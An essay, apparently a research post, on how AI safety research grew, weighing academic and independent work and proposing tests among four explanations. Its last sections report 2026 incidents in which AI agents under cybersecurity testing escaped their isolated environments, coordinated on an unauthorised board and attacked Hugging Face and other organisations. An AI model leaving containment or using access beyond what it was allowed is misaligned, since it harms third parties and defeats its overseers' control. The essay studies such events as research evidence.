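*The role of academia in AI Safety*, a post addressed to effective altruists, argues for moving more safety work into universities. It argues that writing papers forces researchers to find concrete solutions to concrete problems, that academic standing helps the public tell knowledge from quackery, and that universities have the experienced supervisors independent researchers lack.

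Critics replied that the pressure to publish is the problem, because researchers who need papers will study what today's models make easy and choose small, quick problems without asking whether the results will add up to a solution. Another critic predicted that if a donor endowed a professorship in safety, the university would spend the money on its professors' existing work and describe it as safety research in the press release.

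The two sides disagreed about where progress had come from. One critic said that people outside universities, especially Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI and Anthropic, had done most of the work on interpreting the inner mechanisms of models. The post's defender answered that academics had invented the most widely used methods for explaining individual predictions. But Leech's radiology reader thought that over 90 percent of explainability research did very little to show how models work.

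Later events partly support both sides. Interpretability became the largest safety topic at the leading conferences, so academics took it up in large numbers once others had shown them how to work on it. Topics without a convenient experiment remained small, as the critics would expect. One commenter proposed that the safety community define problems and tests, as the ImageNet contest did for image recognition, and leave academics and companies to solve the problems. This division of labour fits the pattern fairly well, but for some problems, defining a good test may be most of the work.

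Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* explains why many dedicated safety researchers avoid journals and conferences altogether. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, peer review in computer science is often poor, and some overworked reviewers leave the reviewing to a chatbot. Researchers who expect transformative AI within a few years also don't want to spend months writing for people they don't know.

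Many safety researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, share friends and funders, and publish on the same web forum, so a popular idea may escape serious criticism. The publication Transformer, which raises this concern, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, the largest funder it discusses, which makes its criticism somewhat more credible. Researchers in natural language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they don't engage with the mainstream literature. One team compared studies of scheming in AI with research from fifty years ago on whether apes could learn language, in which hopeful scientists read too much into what the animals did.

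Companies also filter their research. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff carefully checked papers for unflattering implications, and that researchers avoided projects they did not expect to be able to publish. Another former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

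I would not conclude that safety research belongs mainly in universities, because peer review is a weak check and few alignment papers have been independently replicated, whether or not a journal published them. But someone outside the author's circle has to look for mistakes, and such a person is hard to find on a forum where most readers share the author's assumptions.

### Whether the research comes in time

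In November 2026, after seeing internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speedup. The pace of improvement affects how much time safety researchers have, although this estimate covers only one company and more capable models are not necessarily more dangerous.

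The number of safety papers at the three leading conferences also roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. Comparing this with METR's doubling doesn't show whether safety is keeping up, because METR's figure measures a change in the speed of progress, and nobody knows how many papers it takes to make a more capable model safe.

A growing field also loses more than a steady one when a deadline moves closer, because it does most of its work late. Suppose, with invented numbers, that safety researchers do one unit of useful work this year and double their output every year, and that a dangerous system is four years away. They will have done 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 units by then. If AI progress becomes twice as fast, the system arrives after two years, when they have done only three units, a fifth as much. AI tools that doubled each researcher's output would raise the total to six, but output would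 have to increase fivefold to reach 15.

Faster progress also makes publication delays matter more. If models improve twice as fast, they change as much in the seven months between submitting a paper to NeurIPS and presenting it as they used to in fourteen, so the paper may describe the weaknesses of a model that nobody uses any more. Posting the paper online immediately avoids most of this delay, but careful outside checking still takes time.

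A faster pace also weakens two of the arguments from 2019. Hanson's advice to wait until the problem is clearer made sense for someone who thought advanced AI was probably centuries away, but if it arrives sooner, waiting leaves less time to recruit and train researchers. Shah said that by "gradual" he did not necessarily mean slow in calendar time. Each model may still be only slightly better than the last, but researchers need months to find out why one misbehaved and fix it, and several new models may now come out in that time. Christiano, another of the 2019 optimists, has become more worried about the pace. According to 80,000 Hours, he said in his 2026 Hinton Lectures that capabilities would probably improve much faster in 2027 and 2028 as AI automates AI research.

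Shah replies that AI will speed up safety research as well. Most alignment research looks much like capabilities research, so he expects a system that can automate one to be able to automate the other, provided companies are willing to spend the computing power on it. That condition matters because companies could use the same computing power to make the next model more capable. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks. Much of safety research is working out what to test, and AI may speed that up less.

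He is more worried about governance. AI that is good at machine learning research may not be good at making policy, and he doubts that people who work on governance will want to use it to speed up their work. Finding out how to make governance faster is one of the two jobs he would consider if he had to leave his own.

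## Evidence that would tell the explanations apart

AI safety research has grown quickly, and each of the four models can explain why. Choosing between them requires observations that some of the models predict and others don't. The table describes each model in its simplest form, though a real field may follow a mixture of them. All four models predict the observations marked with an asterisk, so those don't help in choosing between them.

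| Question | Self-correction | Opportunity | Movement | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does research begin? | Once members can see the danger, with or without a campaign | Once a method or data set makes the danger easy to study | Once members organise | After a campaign, grant programme or law |
| Who enters first? | People working closest to the danger | People whose skills suit the new method | Senior members with a complaint, then their students | People whom outsiders pay or persuade |
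| What happens when outside money stops? | Little, while the danger stays visible | Little, while papers still earn credit | It depends on whether members have won posts and journals | Research shrinks |
| Which topics get covered? | The most serious known dangers | The easiest to measure and publish | Those in the movement's programme | Those that advocates and funders name |
| How do fields with outside advocates differ from fields without? | Hardly, given the same evidence | Hardly, given the same methods | Less than fields with and without organisers inside | They do far more safety research |
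| Does the number of papers rise?* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do more researchers say that safety matters?* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does the share of papers with a link to a safety funder fall as the field grows?* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if outsiders mostly persuade people rather than pay them |

### Weighing the falling share of linked papers

The share of safety papers with a detected link to a safety organisation or funder fell from roughly a third to 16 percent in 2026. This looks like evidence for the opportunity model over the outside-pressure model, but its strength depends on how likely the fall would be under each model.

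Suppose, using invented probabilities, that someone starts out thinking the two models are equally likely. Under the opportunity model, the chance of such a fall is 80 percent, because language models gave researchers with no ties to safety organisations something to test. Under the outside-pressure model, it is 60 percent, because a successful campaign also persuades people whose universities already pay them, and their papers don't show its influence. The odds move from 1:1 to 4:3, which raises the probability of the opportunity model from 50 percent to about 57 percent.

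A stricter version of the outside-pressure model holds that outsiders have to pay for the work directly. If that were true, the fall would have had perhaps a 10 percent chance of happening. The odds then become 8:1 in favor of the opportunity model, a probability of 89 percent. The fall is therefore strong evidence against the view that donors must pay for every paper, but very weak evidence against the view that public warnings brought people in.

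This evidence is also easy to count more than once. The rise in unlinked papers and the small number of papers that thank a donor largely repeat it. Treating all three as separate observations, each with a likelihood ratio of 4:3, would raise the probability of the opportunity model to 70 percent with no new information.

Suppose a large funder leaves a topic and research on it is still thriving five years later. If the chance of that is 70 percent under the opportunity model and 20 percent under the outside-pressure model, seeing it would move even odds to 3.5:1 in favor of the opportunity model. That single observation would be stronger evidence than four independent observations like the falling share.

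### Dating papers and campaigns

If research on a danger began before anyone campaigned about it, the campaign can't have started the research. This test works reasonably well for nanoparticles, since toxicologists were studying particles of that size about a decade before the ETC Group's campaign.

For AI, the earliest papers are too easy a test, because Wiener and a few others wrote about control decades before there were advocates. A more useful test would compare the year each topic passed some modest level, say ten papers, with the dates of the relevant warnings, grants and new methods. The data behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the source of the three-conference count, are public, so the paper counts are available from 2019. Nobody seems to have compiled the matching list of warnings, grants and methods for each topic.

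Even a jump right after a campaign might be a coincidence. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) looked at five large conferences from 2017 to 2025 and found that AI topics in general grow through sudden jumps. Comparing safety topics with ordinary AI topics of similar size could therefore show whether safety topics jump after campaigns more often than chance would produce.

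### Following citations and acknowledgements

Ai, Steinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing the Field of Philanthropic and Nonprofit Studies*, mapped the field by linking 60,917 articles according to who cites whom. They found three loosely connected centres of research, on nonprofit organisations, social movements and voluntary action. They also discuss earlier work by LePere-Schloop and Nesbit, who found that many papers using the field's vocabulary hardly cite its main journals. One explanation is that those papers' authors came to the subject separately.

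Researchers could use the same method to sort AI safety papers into those that cite the advocates' work, those that cite papers building on it, and those with no citation link to it. I would trust this method more to show influence than independence, since a researcher who first heard of a problem on a podcast will probably cite a technical paper instead.

Much of the data exists. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) assembled safety papers from 35 laboratories and some individual authors. This could serve as a starting list, though it includes Google Research and Meta and would need some pruning. Roytburg and Miller have co-authorship records that could show whether a newcomer had previously written with someone in the safety community. In December 2026, Garg's *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* sorted the projects at four training programmes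 by theme, so one could check whether unlinked researchers take up the same themes a year or two later.

The citation analysis is still missing, and *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists it as future work. The post estimates that its search missed about 10 percent of links to organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure only from 150 papers to about 167, so unrecorded influence is the larger uncertainty. The easiest way to reduce it may be to ask a random sample of authors when and why they chose their topic.

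### Applicants who just missed a grant

Jacob and Lefgren (2007), in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, compared scientists who narrowly won an NIH grant between 1980 and 2000 with scientists who narrowly missed one. Reviewers score each application, and the chance of funding drops steeply around a certain score. Applicants just on either side of that score should be about equally good, so a later difference between them is probably due to the money.

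A standard research grant, averaging $1.7 million, added only about one paper over the next five years for scientists who would have published about 14 anyway. Postdoctoral fellowships had a larger proportional effect, raising output from 4.6 papers to about 5.3. Jacob and Lefgren suspect that rejected applicants found other funding, because those applicants' papers were no less likely than the winners' to list a funding source.

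This is the counterfactual that matters for a safety funder, but it covers only borderline applicants and misses any benefit to other scientists. It also doesn't show what would happen if the whole programme closed, because other funders could not then support all the refused applicants.

Comparing funded and rejected applicants in AI safety would require reviewers' scores, the names of those rejected, and a record of what both groups worked on afterwards. The researcher should measure the share of each applicant's later papers that are about safety, since a professor who loses a safety grant may publish just as much on something else. The Future of Life Institute, which chose 37 projects to fund in 2015, may have suitable records, but no safety funder seems to have published such a comparison.

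*Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding* warns that comparing winners with near-winners fits many science funding schemes badly, and a foundation whose staff choose grants by judgement may have no cutoff to study. Small samples could also spoil the comparison. Suppose 60 percent of winners and 40 percent of near-winners stay in safety. With 20 people on each side, a gap that size could easily be due to chance, and it would take about 50 on each side for the gap to be twice its standard error. Several funders would probably have to pool their records.

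### What happens after the grant

The models' predictions differ most clearly on what happens when funding stops. The winners of NIH funding whom Myers studied had moved back towards their old subjects after four to five years, as the outside-pressure model predicts.

The recipients of the 2015 AI safety grants have had more than ten years to return to their earlier topics or stay in safety research. An open dataset on Hugging Face lists accepted ICML papers with their authors, abstracts and subject areas. With similar records from other conferences, a student could probably trace every recipient's topics in a few weeks. I don't know of anyone who has published such an analysis.

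Many recipients soon got another safety grant, so their funding never stopped. Restricting the study to people who got no second grant would create a worse problem, because a funder may have turned them down for losing interest. A better study would follow everyone supported by a funder that withdrew for reasons unrelated to their work, such as a donor's bankruptcy or a change of strategy.

### Places that advocates reached at different times

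Comparing subfields of one discipline is fairer than comparing countries, which differ in too many ways, as the United States and Europe did over bioethics.

AI conferences already offer a rough comparison, because safety's share of papers has risen steeply and that of ethics has not. Silva and Oduro found that research on racial harm grew only as fast as ethics research, and that only 30 of the 3,307 safety or ethics papers at four machine learning conferences focused on race. Campaigners and journalists had pressed for work on racial harm too, so outside attention evidently doesn't guarantee a growing share of a field. Advocates may still have contributed to safety's growth, but this comparison can't isolate their effect because safety researchers also got new funders and new models to experiment on in those years.

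*Math for AI safety* (September 2026) may make a cleaner comparison possible. It invites mathematicians to work on a set of open problems, points them to funders and mentors, and tells them to pick a problem "whose language already feels like home". A companion collection records computer-checked proofs and verdicts on submitted solutions. In a few years, someone could compare the branches of mathematics included in the invitation with similar branches that were left out, looking at who took up safety work, when, and whether they had a grant. The comparison will be fair only if the omitted branches were as ready for safety problems as the included ones.

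### The same worry, found twice

If people keep noticing the same danger independently, no single advocate can matter very much. Physicists in Paris and New York independently found in 1939 that fission releases neutrons, so if one group had kept quiet, the discovery would have been delayed by only weeks. By contrast, the warning about mirror life was neglected for decades, which suggests that whoever reopened the question did so much earlier than others would have.

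For AI, one could search old lectures, grant applications and correspondence for researchers who worried about controlling machines before they could have encountered the advocates' arguments. Work in languages other than English would be especially valuable. Nobody appears to have done this systematically, and it will be hard to show that researchers came to the worry independently, because almost everyone has been exposed to it through films about robot uprisings.

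The incidents of 2026 show how easy it is to miscount independent discoveries. Several AI companies reported within weeks of each other that their models had entered outside systems, but they did not all discover this independently. OpenAI disclosed its case on 21 July. Anthropic published its own nine days later and encouraged other laboratories to search their records too.

### Biases in the record

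Fields that never studied their dangers leave few records, so researchers should start with a list of hazards drawn up in advance and follow each one over time, as Grandjean and colleagues did with the EPA's thirteen chemicals. The research agenda that accompanied the 2015 open letter on AI could serve as such a list.

Outside advocates also become insiders. A student whom a charity paid to study safety in 2018 may be a professor or a company researcher by 2026. Researchers who count authors by current employer will then credit the field with raising the alarm itself. They should record what each author was doing, and who was paying, when he or she first took up the subject.

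Relabelling old work can make safety research appear to grow. *Brainrot* (2026) used a broad definition of safety and counted about 600 papers in 2022, or 9 percent of the total at its chosen conferences, and over 2,000 in 2025, or about 12 percent. That is a rise of a third in safety's share of papers. Under the narrow definition used in the three-conference count, the share rose sixfold, from 1.0 to 6.1 percent. The two counts cover somewhat different conferences, but the gap between them is what would be expected if many researchers had moved from older safety topics to fashionable ones. Hill and colleagues' pivot measure could test for relabelling, because a relabelled paper should score close to 0.

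The hardest bias to remove is that advocates may choose fields that are about to grow anyway. Lobbying for a disease tends to coincide with promising science, so a study that ignored this would credit lobbyists with research that would have happened anyway. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls largely to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio. This leads to the opposite error, underestimating the effect of a call, because a neglected topic may grow slowly even when the call has helped.

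Sometimes a single event prompts several groups to act. After the Zika outbreak of 2016–17, Congress asked for research on the virus, and the NIH included it in a call for proposals. A researcher who saw only the request and the call might conclude that Congress had prompted the NIH to act, when the epidemic was an obvious cause of both. Comparing how fast fields were growing before the advocates arrived helps avoid the first two errors, but not this one.

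### The 2026 incidents as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), independent investigators counted about 1,200 agents on an unauthorised message board over six days, and about 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) then reported break-ins at three other organisations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) recounts another case, which the UK AI Security Institute disclosed on 4 August. Meta and Google reported incidents in August and September, and more details came out in October.

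This gives researchers an unplanned shock with a known date, which they rarely have. Myers describes two biomedical studies that used such shocks, one based on retracted papers and the other on scientists' early deaths. In both, scientists from neighbouring fields moved into the affected area afterwards.

The four models predict different responses. If the self-correction model is right, research on containing and monitoring AI agents should rise quickly, including among people with no link to a safety organisation. The opportunity model predicts a rise only once researchers have transcripts or a convenient test to work with. The movement model predicts that AI researchers will organise first, with new workshops and senior people leading them. If the outside-pressure model is right, little should change until new grants or laws arrive, perhaps a year or more later.

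Comparing safety topics related to the incidents with other safety topics would help separate the effect of the shock from general growth. Suppose, with invented numbers, that papers on containing and monitoring agents rise from 0.5 to 1.5 percent of submissions, while the rest of safety research rises from 7.5 to 9 percent. The first share has grown by a factor of 3 and the second by a factor of 1.2, a ratio of 2.5. Splitting the new papers by whether their authors have links to safety organisations would help to choose between the models.

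ICLR is the best source because it makes even rejected papers public. But its first deadline after the incidents is a bad one to use, because authors had only about two months to respond and total submissions rose sharply. ICLR (2026) reports 19,525 valid submissions for the 2026 conference, while Hiemstra (2026), in a social media post, puts the number for 2027 at 60,000. I have found no official figure for 2027. If Hiemstra's figure is right and safety stayed at 8 percent of submissions, the number of safety papers would rise from about 1,600 to 4,800 without any change in researchers' interests.

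ICLR also now limits each author to 20 papers and new authors to one, partly because AI tools make it easy to produce something that looks like a paper. About 20 percent of the 2026 submissions had no author qualified to review, so the limit affects a large group, especially the newcomers who matter most to this test. Using preprints doesn't avoid the problem. In July, the same month as the first disclosures, CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv, the main site for preprints in computer science, would suspend authors for a year if they posted unchecked AI output. Later deadlines, in January, May and September 2027, will give researchers more time to respond, but analysts will have to use shares rather than counts and analyze established authors separately.

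There was also a good deal of advocacy that summer. *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) includes a photograph of a protest march in San Francisco on 11 July, before the first disclosure. Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports the break-ins alongside open letters and nationwide protests against data centres. Either the advocacy or the incidents could explain a rise in general safety research, but a rise confined to research on escaping agents would be easier to attribute to the incidents.

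By early December nobody seemed to have published a before-and-after count, but some papers had appeared. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research, both part of the organised safety community, published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In September *AI Safety: Not Optional, Not Later* (2026) used the incidents to argue for more safety work. In October *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) analysed the July attack using an existing branch of mathematics about large crowds whose members each react to the crowd as a whole. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examined the British case in November.

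The October paper fits the opportunity model because it applies an existing tool to a new problem, but its authors could equally have been alarmed. Not everyone who was struck by the incident took up safety. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* started from the idea that agents able to coordinate for days on an attack might do useful research if someone gave them a better problem. A search for papers that mention the incident would count this one along with the safety papers.

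The result of the test may depend on researchers' access to company information. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts and let employees share confidential information with it, but a university researcher with no such agreement has much less to study. If papers by unconnected authors increase only after companies release transcripts, that would favour the opportunity model. If those authors start building their own escape tests without waiting for transcripts, that would support the self-correction model.
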